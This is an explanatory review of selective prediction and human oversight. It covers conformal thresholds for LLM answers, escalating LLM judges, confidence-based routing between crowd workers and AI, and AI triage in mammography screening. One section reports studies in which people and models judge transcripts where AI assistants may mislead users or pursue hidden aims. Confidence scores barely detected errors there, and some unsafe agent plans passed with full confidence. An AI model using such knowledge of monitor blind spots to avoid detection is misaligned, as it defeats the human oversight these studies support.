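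Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, measured how often this happens. They call their standard method conformal risk control, although it uses the binomial bound from the procedure above. Three small models answered 1,172 multiple-choice science questions from ARC-Challenge. In each of 500 trials, the researchers randomly split the questions in half, set a threshold on one half with a 10% error target, and tested it on the other.

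With one threshold for all questions, the model Qwen3-4B answered 85% of them with an average error rate of 7%. Its error rate still exceeded 10% in 11% of trials, more than the intended 5%. Some of this will be noise in the test halves, and the search over 100 thresholds did not correct for trying so many. When Salem and colleagues divided the questions into easy, medium and hard, the error rate in the worst group exceeded 10% far more often, in 70% to 96% of trials, depending on the model and the mix of questions.

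A change in the mix of questions can then break the overall bound. When the threshold was set using equal numbers of easy, medium and hard questions but half of the test questions were hard, Qwen exceeded the target in 47% of trials. Hard questions were those on which Qwen itself had low confidence, which exaggerates the effect. When difficulty was measured by another model's confidence, the figure was 31%.

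To remedy this, Salem and colleagues set a separate threshold for each group and correct for the number of groups. Qwen then never exceeded the overall target in the original 500 trials, but it answered only 48% of the questions. A single threshold strict enough to answer the same number protected the worst group equally well, so the extra safety came mainly from accepting fewer answers. However, setting thresholds by group produced a safe level automatically, while an overseer with one threshold would not have known how strict to make it.

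### AI judges that escalate

Companies that compare chatbots often use a language model to judge which of two responses people would prefer. Jung and colleagues built a system in which a small model, Mistral-7B, judges first and passes the comparison to GPT-3.5 if it isn't confident enough. GPT-3.5 can likewise pass it to GPT-4, and if GPT-4 isn't confident enough either, the system gives no verdict.

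One method gets a confidence score by showing the model examples of people's preferences, asking for its verdict, repeating this with up to five different sets of examples, and averaging the probabilities. For GPT-4 on one collection of chatbot responses, this raised the AUROC from 0.64 with ordinary token probabilities to 0.72.

They then used 500 comparisons already judged by people to set the thresholds, aiming for 85% agreement with people in at least 90% of repeated runs. These are the results for real conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote on responses:

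| Method | Coverage | Runs that reached 85% agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Accept GPT-4's verdict when its confidence is at least 85% | 95.2% | 0.1% |
| GPT-4, lowest threshold with observed agreement above 85% | 60.9% | 54.4% |
| Three models, thresholds set with the upper bound | 63.2% | 91.0% |

The three-model system agreed with people on 85.8% of the comparisons it judged. Taking GPT-4's confidence at face value almost always missed the target. Using a track record without allowing for luck met the target about half the time, as one would expect from a threshold set right at the target.

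Human raters also disagreed more about the comparisons that the system declined to judge. With the target at 90%, the majority view had the support of 82% of raters on those comparisons and 90% on the others. Escalating such a case to one person may therefore produce an opinion that many others would reject.

*Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (2026) tested a trained confidence score in the same kind of system, again with a target of 85% agreement. With one set of three models, the score met the target in 94.8% and 92.7% of runs on two datasets, but in only 79.2% and 51.6% on two others. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026), a judge that is unsure about a factual answer searches the web for evidence and tries again. It flags the case for human review only if it is still unsure.

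Escalation can also save money without losing accuracy. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which JEV, a cheap model that returns only a verdict and probabilities, escalates its doubtful verdicts to GPT-6 Astra. On 1,610 new comparisons, with a threshold fixed in advance, JEV escalated 31%. The combination was 0.9 percentage points more accurate than GPT-6 Astra alone and cost 41% as much. On two harder sets of questions, with new thresholds, JEV had to escalate 74% to match GPT-6 Astra.

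### Scores that work on one task and fail on another

A score that ranks answers well on one task may rank them badly on another. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (Phalod, 2026) compared P(True), the self-check described in the previous section, with the average and total log-probability of the words in the chosen option. It tested these scores on ARC-Challenge and on TruthfulQA, a test whose questions invite common misconceptions. The table shows the AUROCs.

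| Model and test | Average log-probability | Total log-probability | Self-check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B, ARC-Challenge | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Qwen-7B, TruthfulQA | 0.59 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| Qwen-1.5B, ARC-Challenge | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Qwen-1.5B, TruthfulQA | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| TinyLlama, ARC-Challenge | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| TinyLlama, TruthfulQA | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.36 |

For Qwen-1.5B, the self-check was the best confidence score on the science questions in ARC-Challenge and the worst on the misconceptions in TruthfulQA. TinyLlama's self-check was worse than chance on TruthfulQA, so its wrong answers tended to get higher confidence than its right ones. Qwen-7B's self-check beat the average log-probability on both tests, but an overseer who used it and allowed at most 10% errors could accept 46% of the model's answers on ARC-Challenge and only 0.3% on TruthfulQA. Phalod suggests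 that a model may notice a slip in its reasoning but not a falsehood it has learned, although the two tests differ in too many ways to establish this.

JEV's confidence was similarly unreliable. When Li and colleagues used it to find false statements in long answers without a reference text, its average confidence was 91%, but it agreed with the human labels only 53.5% of the time. Its AUROC was 0.50, which is chance level, so no threshold would have helped.

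A threshold can fail when the prompt changes, even if the questions stay the same. Salem and colleagues set a threshold for Qwen using an ordinary prompt, and the error rate was 7.3%. When they changed the prompt to ask for step-by-step reasoning, the error rate at the same threshold was 20.3%, twice the target. A new threshold lowered the error rate to 6.7%, but the model then answered only 36% of the questions. Some changes do less harm. Jung and colleagues set their thresholds on comparisons between one group of chatbots, tested them on a different group, and still met their targets in more than 90% of runs.

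The number of new cases an overseer must mark depends on the target. Salem and colleagues moved Llama-3.1-8B from a general exam to ARC-Challenge and set the threshold using only marked questions from the new test. With 25 questions, the method accepted no answers, because a model that is wrong 10% of the time still has a 7% chance of answering all 25 correctly. With 50 questions it accepted 28% of answers, and with 500 it accepted 70%.

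## Two oversight studies that route cases by AI confidence

Escalating a doubtful answer helps only if the reviewer is more likely than the AI to get it right. Two studies tested this by having people and an AI judge the same material separately. Software then used the AI's answer when its confidence was high and the people's answer when it was low. The researchers call this hybridization, or confidence-based routing.

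Earlier research gave little reason to expect a gain. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) analysed 106 experiments that compared people, AI systems and the two together. On average, the combinations did significantly worse than the better of the two alone. According to a summary by MIT Sloan, combinations were more likely to succeed on tasks where people outperformed the AI. Routing is meant to find cases where people do better within a task where the AI is better overall.

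### Checking facts in a chatbot's answers

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, used 1,918 sentences that Google's Gemini chatbot had written in reply to real users. Three trained fact-checkers rated each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and the study treated their majority verdict as the truth.

The AI was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro trained to check facts. It split a sentence into separate claims, searched the web, picked out quotations as evidence, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict on the whole sentence. Jain and colleagues ran this procedure 50 times per sentence and discarded runs that broke the required format, which left about 33 on average. The most common verdict became the AI's answer, and its confidence was the share of valid runs that reached that verdict. If 20 of 33 valid runs rate a sentence accurate, the answer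 is "accurate" with 61% confidence. Because there were only two possible verdicts, the AI's confidence was always between 50% and 100%.

The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences. Jain and colleagues also had 475 online workers judge the same sentences without the AI's help. Individual workers were right 75.1% of the time, and their majority vote, based on about 5.5 ratings per sentence, was right on 80.6% of the sentences. An overseer who had to pick one source for every sentence would pick the AI.

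Sending people the 280 sentences on which the AI's confidence was 62% or less raised combined accuracy to 89.3%. The table shows why, and its first row follows from the other two.

| AI's confidence | Sentences | AI right | People's majority right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 62% | 1,638 | 92% | 82% |
| 62% or less | 280 | 60.5% | 71.3% |
| All | 1,918 | 87.7% | 80.6% |

Routing changes the result only on the 280 sentences, so the gain is their share of the total multiplied by people's lead on them:

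$$0.877+\frac{280}{1918}\,(0.713-0.605)=0.877+0.016=0.893$$

The gain is about 30 more sentences rated correctly. The AI was 32 points less accurate on the doubtful sentences than on the others, while people were only about 11 points less accurate, so people did better than the AI on the doubtful ones. (An appendix to the paper gives 84.7% for the people's overall majority vote, which would make their drop larger but would not change the gain.) At these workers' pace, rating the 280 sentences took about 60 hours, or two hours for each additional correct answer.

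The AI got about 236 sentences wrong, and the system accepted more than half of those, about 125, without review. The sentences it accepted unchecked had an error rate of 7.6%. Even if reviewers had judged the other 280 sentences perfectly, overall accuracy would have risen only to about 93.5%.

Jain and colleagues picked the 62% threshold because it gave one of the highest combined accuracies on these same sentences. They acknowledge that they had no separate set for choosing it, so some of the gain may be luck. A range of thresholds below 74% also beat the AI alone, and the 62% threshold worked again when people rated the sentences in a later round, which is reassuring. But the later round used the same sentences and AI scores, so it can't show how well the threshold would work on new material.

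They also write that routing "requires a well calibrated AI rater", and explain this as accuracy rising with confidence. That describes discrimination rather than calibration, and discrimination is all that a threshold chosen from marked cases requires. Routing worked here because the least confident 15% of sentences contained almost half of the errors. Treated as a high-or-low label, the score has an AUROC of about 0.68, and the full score should do better because accuracy kept rising with confidence.

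### What reviewers should see

Jain and colleagues ran ten experiments, with about 72 people in each, on whether people who review the doubtful sentences should see the AI's work. One group worked unaided. Another saw only the AI's search results, and a third saw those results and the quotations the AI had selected as evidence. Six groups saw different combinations of the AI's reasoning, judgments and confidence. The last saw a "debate", two outputs that argued for opposite verdicts.

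Only the evidence display clearly improved individual accuracy on the 280 sentences, from 67.3% to 73.3%. The table compares this display with one that also showed the AI's reasoning and judgments. The 45% is an estimate from the other figures in its row.

| What people saw | All 280 sentences | Where the AI was right | Where the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
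| Search results and evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasoning and judgments | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

People who saw the AI's reasoning and judgments followed it whether it was right or wrong, so they lost most of what they had gained from its right answers. Evidence helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. Jain and colleagues suggest that a quotation from a website can be useful even if the AI drew the wrong conclusion from it.

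People who saw only the AI's overall judgment and its confidence were also less accurate than unaided people on the sentences the AI got wrong. They over-relied on the AI even though its confidence in these sentences was never above 62%, which the display described as low. Jain and colleagues offered some groups a bonus equal to their hourly pay for reaching 80% accuracy, but this didn't stop the over-reliance either. With the bonus, unaided people did better on the sentences the AI got wrong, but people who saw its reasoning and judgments still did much worse on them than unaided people offered the same bonus.

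The debate and the search results alone caused no over-reliance, but they didn't help either. The debate had twice as much text as any other display, so people may have ignored it.

The case for showing evidence is weaker than it looks in the table. With nine displays to compare, there was a nearly one-in-five chance that at least one would look this good by luck. Jain and colleagues ran a further experiment in which 264 people saw the evidence, with enough ratings per sentence for a majority vote. The vote was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences, and the combined accuracy rose to 91.3%. But this experiment had no unaided group, and they compared its results with the unaided votes from the first round. It was also open to everyone who had taken part before, and they acknowledge that practice may have contributed to the result.

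A later round used people with more practice and included an unaided group. All figures in this table use majority votes on the 280 sentences and the AI's answers on the rest.

| Round | What reviewers saw | Combined accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| First | Nothing from the AI | 89.3% |
| Further experiment | Search results and evidence | 91.3% |
| Later, practised | Nothing from the AI | 90.3% |
| Later, practised | Search results and evidence | 90.5% |
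| Later, practised | Evidence, reasoning and judgments | 89.3% |
| Later, practised | Evidence, reasoning, judgments and confidence | 88.9% |

The votes in the later round combined fewer ratings per sentence, so comparisons are safest within that round. There, evidence added 0.2 points, which could easily be chance, and the full display reduced individual accuracy on the 280 sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. Routing still worked, because all four groups ended above the AI's 87.7%. The 91.3% therefore probably reflects both evidence and practice, and the later round suggests that practice accounted for much of the gain.

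### The same method on a wider range of questions

Rishub Jain, who co-led the DeepMind study, also directed one by Xu and colleagues, which tried routing on 1,886 items from nine datasets. The items included graduate-level science questions, long stories, logic puzzles, fact-finding and the detection of deceptive AI assistants. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini answered each item 20 times and stated its confidence each time. The researchers took its most common answer as final and used the average confidence it had stated with that answer. More than 400 online workers answered the same items, at least three per item.

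Xu and colleagues left one dataset out of the routing tests because the AI got 98.3% of it right. They used 40% of the remaining items to recalibrate the scores and choose thresholds, then tested the routing on the other 952. Testing on separate items avoids the main weakness of the DeepMind design. The AI alone was right on 68.9% of the test items, the human majority vote on 49.9%, and the best routing rule on 69.3%.

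The gain of 0.4 points amounts to four items. Xu and colleagues had calculated that they would need about 1,500 items to detect a gain like the one in the DeepMind study. They estimated that their 952 items gave them a 5.4% chance of detecting a 0.4-point gain, barely above the 5% chance of a false positive if routing had no effect. The result is compatible with a small benefit, no benefit or slight harm.

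A breakdown of the 952 items shows how much better routing could have done:

| Who was right | Items | Share | AI's average confidence (recalibrated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 390 | 41.0% | 81% |
| Only the AI | 266 | 27.9% | 77% |
| Only people | 85 | 8.9% | 65% |
| Neither | 211 | 22.2% | 52% |

Sending an item to people changes the score only if exactly one side is right:

$$\text{gain over the AI}=\frac{(\text{routed items only people got right})-(\text{routed items only the AI got right})}{\text{all items}}$$

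A perfect router would send people the 85 items that only they got right and would reach 77.8% accuracy. The actual system sent them nine of those items. Since the net gain was four, it must also have sent them about five items that only the AI got right. Xu and colleagues tried every possible threshold on the test items themselves, and the best reached only 69.5%, so a badly chosen threshold doesn't explain the shortfall.

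Low AI confidence was a sign that an item was hard, but a poor guide to whether a person would do better on it. As the last column shows, the AI's confidence was lowest on items that neither people nor the AI got right, where review would not have helped. It averaged 65% on items that only people got right, not far below the 77% on items that only the AI got right, where review would have introduced errors.

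### Confidence on deception tasks

Three of the datasets contained transcripts of conversations or tasks in which an AI assistant might have misled someone or pursued a hidden aim. People and GPT-5-mini judged whether the assistant's behaviour was suspicious. GPT-5-mini was right on 76.8% of these 306 items, but its confidence barely distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones. Xu and colleagues computed confidence in 39 ways, including stated confidence, agreement between repeated answers and recalibrated versions of both, and the highest AUROC was 0.52. On 191 low-confidence items from all eight datasets, the highest AUROC was about 0.81.

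Recalibration could not improve the routing. When confidence was measured by agreement between answers, recalibration cut the ECE from 25.5 points to 5.2 but left the AUROC at 0.514. Xu and colleagues recognise this limit, but elsewhere they blame poor calibration for the small gains from routing and expect better calibration to increase them.

They also consider deception the most promising area for combining people and AI, because it supplied 28 of the 85 items that only people got right, despite making up less than a fifth of the test. That count overstates what people contributed. The questions had two possible answers, so random guessing would get half of the AI's errors right on average. People were right on 28 of the 49 deception items the AI got wrong, and guessing would have been right on 24 or 25. On the dataset with the largest apparent opportunity, people were right on 14 of the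 AI's 27 errors, almost exactly the number expected from guessing.

Some evidence suggests that people and AI differ in skill. In one dataset, people caught manipulation of a kind familiar from everyday life, and the AI caught technical threats, with almost no overlap. But that pattern comes from about a dozen items.

The failure of confidence on these tasks may not be permanent. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, tested another model, Qwen3.5-9B, on two of the three deception datasets. They calculated AUROC within each dataset so that differences in difficulty between datasets could not inflate it. Agreement between five answers had an average AUROC of 0.62. The researchers also trained an add-on to the model, using only 348 marked answers from all the datasets, to predict from the question, reasoning and answer whether the answer was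 right. Its average AUROC was 0.73. It did better than agreement where the model repeated the same mistake every time, which agreement can't detect. On the harder dataset, though, its AUROC was only about 0.67.

### Showing people the AI's two best answers

Xu and colleagues also tested ways of helping people with the 122 test-set items where the AI was least confident. In one condition, people saw the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. Individual accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the AI's 37.7%.

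| | Items | People unaided | People shown two answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 46 | 43.5% | 60.9% |
| AI wrong | 76 | 19.3% | 24.6% |
| All | 122 | 28.4% | 38.3% |

About two-thirds of the improvement came from items the AI got right. The 5.3-point rise on items it got wrong could be chance (95% interval −2.2 to 12.7 points). Even if the rise is real, it doesn't necessarily mean that people spotted the AI's mistakes, because the AI's second answer was sometimes correct. When the AI's main answer was wrong, people adopted one of its suggestions 61% of the time and were right in 22% of those cases. When they rejected both suggestions, they were right 29% of the time.

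Someone who copied the AI's first answer every time would also have scored 37.7%. People who reach that score mostly by adopting the AI's correct answers add little for an overseer, who already has the AI's answers. The overseer needs people who can correctly answer the 76 items the AI got wrong, but about three-quarters of people's answers to those items were still wrong.

The other form of help split each item into smaller questions. The AI answered them all, people had to answer the ones where its confidence was below 80%, and the AI then combined the results. On fact-finding, this raised the majority vote's accuracy from 45% to 55% on 20 items, since people could look up one missing fact at a time. On deception, the method got all 17 items wrong. The AI's smaller questions were about the subject of the conversation, not whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously. The AI was also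 confident about most of them, so people had to answer few. In a system like this, people's attention is directed by the AI's confidence, and in these cases it was directed away from the problem.

### Why routing worked better on the fact-checks

In both studies, low confidence picked out cases where the AI often failed. GPT-5-mini was right on 38% of its 122 least confident items and about 73% of the others, a gap even wider than the fact-checker's. Apart from the deception tasks, then, poor discrimination between the AI's right and wrong answers can't be the whole explanation for the smaller gain. The larger difference was in how people did on the cases they received:

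| On the AI's least confident cases | Jain and colleagues (280) | Xu and colleagues (122) |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 60.5% | 37.7% |
| People's majority vote right | 71.3% | 35.2% |
| Individuals right, where the AI was right | 71.3% | 43.5% |
| Individuals right, where the AI was wrong | 61.5% | 19.3% |

An unaided fact-checker was nearly as accurate on items the AI got wrong as on items it got right, so the person and the AI made largely separate mistakes. In Xu and colleagues' study, people's accuracy fell by more than half on the items the AI got wrong. Some of this difference comes from the format. A guess between "accurate" and "inaccurate" is right half the time, while many of Xu and colleagues' items had four or more options or required a written answer.

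The overlap of errors also shows up across all 952 test items. Shi and colleagues give a formula for it. If the mistakes of people and AI were independent, the share of items that only people got right would be people's accuracy times the AI's error rate:

$$0.499\times0.311=15.5\%$$

The actual share was 8.9%, so shared mistakes removed more than 40% of the opportunity.

The reviewers' skill also mattered. Both studies used online workers without specialist training, who are suited to checking a sentence with a web search but not to answering graduate-level chemistry questions. On the hardest exam in Xu and colleagues' set, people got 12.5% of the questions right. Xu and colleagues point out that experts might have corrected many more of the AI's errors. On the fact-finding questions, which most resemble Jain and colleagues' task, routing raised accuracy from 86.7% to 88.3%, about the same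 gain as in the DeepMind study. Three of the four extra right answers came from these questions. A gain of three answers could be luck, but it fits the idea that routing helps when the reviewers can do the task.

People's skill can also change during a study. Between rounds of the DeepMind experiments, unaided individuals improved by nearly 7 points on the 280 routed sentences, which adds about one point to the combined accuracy without any change to the AI. Few experiments allow for such changes. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) argues that research on human–AI collaboration should build in learning and test its effects. If reviewers improve, a routing threshold chosen when they were novices may send them too few cases a few months later.

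### A larger test with more evenly matched people and AI

The AI's 19-point lead over people may explain Xu and colleagues' result. Shi and colleagues, again led by Rishub Jain, removed most of that gap. They used 3,957 items from eight datasets related to AI safety, on which the majority vote of unaided people was right 62.5% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right 65.3%. People alone were right on 12.7% of the items and Sonnet alone on 15.5%, so a router that always chose correctly between them would have reached 78.0%.

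Routing still gained nothing on average. Shi and colleagues tested 260 combinations of dataset, confidence score, recalibration method and pairing of people with an AI. For each combination, they used the routing rule that did best on the test items, which biases the results in favor of routing. Even so, routing scored an average of 0.3 points lower than using only the people or only the AI, whichever did better on that dataset.

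Some of the rules sent very few cases to people. With Gemini 3 Flash, the fitted threshold sent only 54 of 3,163 test questions. This corrected 15 of the 418 AI errors that people could have corrected. Recalibration did not solve the problem. It lowered expected calibration error (ECE) to between 4 and 9 points across all the datasets together, but ECE within single datasets stayed between 14 and 18. An overseer who handles only one kind of case would face the larger error.

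The researchers also tried routing by the content of the question. They wrote rules based on the patterns in Xu and colleagues' study, such as people's skill at noticing social manipulation, and had GPT-5.4-mini use the rules to send each question to a person or the AI. On average across the eight datasets, this method scored about one point below the AI alone, a difference that could be due to chance. It did better than the AI on one deception dataset and worse on questions about culture.

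Shi and colleagues' results on assistance follow the pattern of the two earlier studies, but the loss was larger. In one condition, people saw three candidate answers in random order, with a short rationale for each and no confidence figures. In the other, they worked through smaller questions that the AI had mostly answered already.

| People's majority vote | All items | Items the assisting AI got wrong: unaided | Same items: assisted |
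|---|---|---|---|
| Three candidate answers (Sonnet) | 62.5% → 61.7% | 36.7% | 20.6% |
| Smaller questions (Gemini) | 62.5% → 64.5% | 36.2% | 21.8% |

Overall accuracy barely changed, because people improved on the items the AI got right. An overseer who looked only at overall accuracy would conclude the assistance was harmless or slightly useful, even though it had removed about 40% of the corrections people could have made. Shi and colleagues' records do not show whether people were randomly assigned to the conditions, so differences between the groups may account for part of the drop in corrections.

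Some of the AI's errors would have passed any confidence threshold. In one dataset, the task was to judge whether an AI agent's plan was safe to carry out. On 39 of the unsafe plans, all five of Sonnet's answers gave the same wrong verdict, while the majority of unaided people got it right. By the measure that Jain and colleagues used for their fact-checker, Sonnet's confidence on those plans was 100%.

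## Breast screening with AI triage

Unlike the online workers in the routing studies, whose mistakes harmed nobody, the reviewers in breast screening are trained radiologists, and their mistakes can be fatal. Doctors eventually learn from biopsies and later diagnoses which women had cancer, so researchers can check whether leaving a person out of a decision did harm.

Many European programmes use double reading, in which two radiologists read every mammogram (an X-ray of the breast) and decide whether to recall the woman for more tests. A third reader or a consensus meeting may settle difficult cases.

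Missing a cancer delays treatment. Some missed cancers are found later as interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one is due. *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* describes interval cancers as more aggressive than those found at screening, with higher mortality and more invasive treatment. They make up around 30% of cancers in screened women, according to *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening*, although some grow too fast or are too hard to see for any reader to catch. The opposite error is to recall a healthy woman, which can lead to anxiety and unnecessary, invasive and expensive procedures, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*.

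Only about 7 in 1,000 women in the Swedish trial described below had a cancer that surfaced within two years, so overall accuracy is as uninformative here as it was for Finley's tornado forecasts. Researchers instead report sensitivity, the share of cancers that a procedure catches, and specificity, the share of healthy women it does not recall.

Because cancer is rare, the second radiologist spends most of the time on mammograms that the first has rightly cleared. If software can identify the mammograms where cancer is very unlikely, reading those a second time will find few cancers and may add false recalls. The software must be good at telling these mammograms from the rest, and fewer people would look for any cancer in the group it marked safe.

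### Learning where the radiologist does better

CoDoC, a system from Google and DeepMind, was an early attempt to leave radiologists out of some decisions entirely. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) described a first version, and *Nature Medicine* published the final one in 2023. CoDoC works alongside an existing diagnostic AI, which gives each mammogram a score and recommends recall if the score is above a cutoff. CoDoC uses only this score to decide whether to accept the AI's recommendation or escalate the case to radiologists, who then read the mammogram without AI.

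To learn this, it needs three facts about each past case: the AI's score, the clinician's opinion, and whether the woman turned out to have cancer. Let $z$ be the score and $\lambda$ a weight between 0 and 1 that sets how much catching cancers counts against clearing healthy women. Where the AI would recall the woman, the benefit of asking the clinician instead is

$$A(z)=(1-\lambda)\,f(z,\text{clinician clears}\mid\text{healthy})-\lambda\,f(z,\text{clinician clears}\mid\text{cancer})$$

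Here $f$ measures how common each combination of score and opinion is among healthy women or among women with cancer. The first term counts false recalls that the clinician would prevent, and the second counts cancers that the clinician would miss. Where the AI would clear the woman, the benefit is

$$A(z)=\lambda\,f(z,\text{clinician recalls}\mid\text{cancer})-(1-\lambda)\,f(z,\text{clinician recalls}\mid\text{healthy})$$

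CoDoC escalates wherever $A(z)$ is above zero.

CoDoC uses the track record to estimate how likely cancer is at a given AI score and how well radiologists do on mammograms with that score. The score alone isn't enough, because a score of 0.3 need not mean a 30% chance of cancer, and even if it did, it wouldn't show how well radiologists do on those mammograms. CoDoC escalates cases at scores where radiologists have done better than the AI, which are not necessarily the scores where the AI is least sure.

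The weak point is the small number of cancers, only 243 of the 12,169 cases the researchers used to fit the British version. With so few, many different score ranges fit the past cases about equally well, and some will fail on new ones. CoDoC therefore smooths the record by counting each past case toward nearby scores too. On large datasets, this performed almost the same as a plain search for the best thresholds, but it did better on a small American dataset.

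The main test used old records from 25,856 British women, 414 of whom were diagnosed with cancer within 39 months. That period is longer than the three years between screenings, which helps explain why the sensitivities look low.

| Procedure | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
| Double reading | 67.6% | 96.1% |
| CoDoC with double reading, set to find more cancers | 71.0% | 95.1% |
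| CoDoC with double reading, set to reduce false recalls | 68.3% | 96.9% |
| CoDoC with one reader, set to reduce false recalls | 64.4% | 96.5% |

In the fourth row, CoDoC would have caught about three more cancers than double reading and falsely recalled about 200 fewer women. The number of readings per woman would have fallen from 2.1 to 0.7, which implies that no radiologist would have looked at roughly two-thirds of the mammograms. (The abstract puts the cut in false positives at 25%, but these specificities imply about 20%.)

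The claim for the last row is weaker. Dvijotham and colleagues say this procedure is more accurate than double reading and uses 15% of one reader's workload, but its sensitivity is 3.2 points lower, which is about 13 of the 414 cancers. In their statistical tests, a procedure counted as no worse if it was within five percentage points. That margin is generous, because each point of sensitivity represents about four women with cancer.

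The researchers also tried CoDoC with five commercial systems that look for signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays from Bangladesh. It reduced false positives for three of them. For the two most accurate systems, the researchers checked whether any rule based on the AI's score could have helped. They allowed up to ten separate score ranges and fitted them directly to the test cases. Even with that unfair advantage, the gain over the AI alone was close to zero, because the radiologists were not better than those two systems at any scores where it would have mattered.

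All of these results were calculated from old records. The radiologists had given their opinions before CoDoC existed, and they might read mammograms differently if they knew they were seeing only the cases the software had passed to them.

### The Swedish trial

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) put an AI-supported procedure into routine use and randomly assigned women to it. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes how the procedure worked at four sites in south-west Sweden between April 2021 and December 2022.

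A commercial system, Transpara, gave each mammogram in the AI group a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. The manufacturer set the scale so that about a tenth of mammograms would get each score. A 10 therefore marks roughly the riskiest tenth rather than a stated chance of cancer. This ranking is enough for triage. In practice, 7.2% of mammograms scored 10, and about 92% of the women in the AI group had a single reading. The software failed to score 342 mammograms, which went to ordinary double reading.

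The radiologists could see the score while they read. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious areas, but the radiologists were told to turn on these marks only after finishing their own reading.

The figures for interval cancers, sensitivity and specificity come from the trial's latest paper, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). The trial randomised 105,934 women, and the analysis excluded 19 of them.

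| | AI-supported | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Healthy women recalled | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The AI-supported procedure found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings and almost the same number of false recalls. The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, those diagnosed between screenings, because cancers that a lone reader missed would be expected to appear then. The trial was designed to test whether the new procedure would raise that rate by no more than 20%. The observed rate was 12% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the procedure met this standard. Because the interval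 includes no change, a real reduction is likely but not established.

Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only about 11 fewer interval cancers (82 versus 93, calculated from the rates). Random assignment should have given the two groups similar numbers of cancers to begin with, so unless chance gave the AI group more, most of the 76 would not have caused symptoms within two years. They would have been found at a later screening, or never. Finding a cancer that would never have caused harm leads to unnecessary treatment, and it still raises the sensitivity figure.

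The types of tumour found are somewhat reassuring. Of the 76 extra cancers, 53 were invasive, and most of the increase was in small tumours that had not reached the lymph nodes. Among cancers still confined to the milk ducts, the AI group had 12 more of the most dangerous grade and no more of the least dangerous. Gommers and colleagues also count fewer large interval cancers (38 against 48) and fewer of the more aggressive types (43 against 59), though they present these differences as descriptive, not as tested results. It will take many more years to learn whether women screened this way live longer.

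### What a calibration plot would have missed

A plot of the share of women with cancer at each Transpara score would show whether higher scores went with more cancers. It couldn't show what a radiologist does after seeing a score of 3 or 10, and the women's outcomes depended on that.

Hernström and colleagues wanted the scores to influence the readers. They hoped that knowing how common cancer was at each score would make readers more reluctant to recall women with low scores and more careful when examining the scans of women with high ones. They also told the readers to recall every woman whose score was in the top 1%, except for obvious false alarms, but the readers recalled only 38.9% of these women. If the readers had followed the software more closely, false recalls could have been far higher, even though the scores and the calibration plot would have been the same.

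The radiologists' behavior may also have changed during the trial. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, gives the interim detection rates for the first 80,033 women as 6.1 per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without. Subtracting the interim cancers from the final totals leaves about 94 with AI and 58 without among the remaining 26,000 or so women, a 60% increase compared with 20% in the interim results. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists got used to the system and came to trust it more as they saw the results of their recalls, but chance could also have produced the jump.

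The trial tested the triage, the visible scores and the marks on the image together, so its results don't show how much each contributed. It also took place in one region, with one make of scanner, one AI system and 16 radiologists, in a country that recalls few women. The trial is strong evidence that a low score can replace the second radiologist. But because at least one radiologist read every mammogram, it did not test CoDoC's more radical proposal of replacing both.

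### Radiologists who follow wrong suggestions

When only one radiologist reads a mammogram, nobody else can notice if they trust a bad score. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) measured how often such over-reliance happens. In the study, 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks, with suggestions from what they were told was an AI. The 11 least experienced had been reading mammograms for five months on average, according to Diagnostic Imaging. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the system a short clean record, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

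| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Readers' experience made almost no difference to their accuracy when the AI's suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the most experienced group chose the correct category more than twice as often as the least experienced, but still chose the wrong one more than half the time. An overseer who judged these readers only on cases the AI got right would see almost no difference between the groups.

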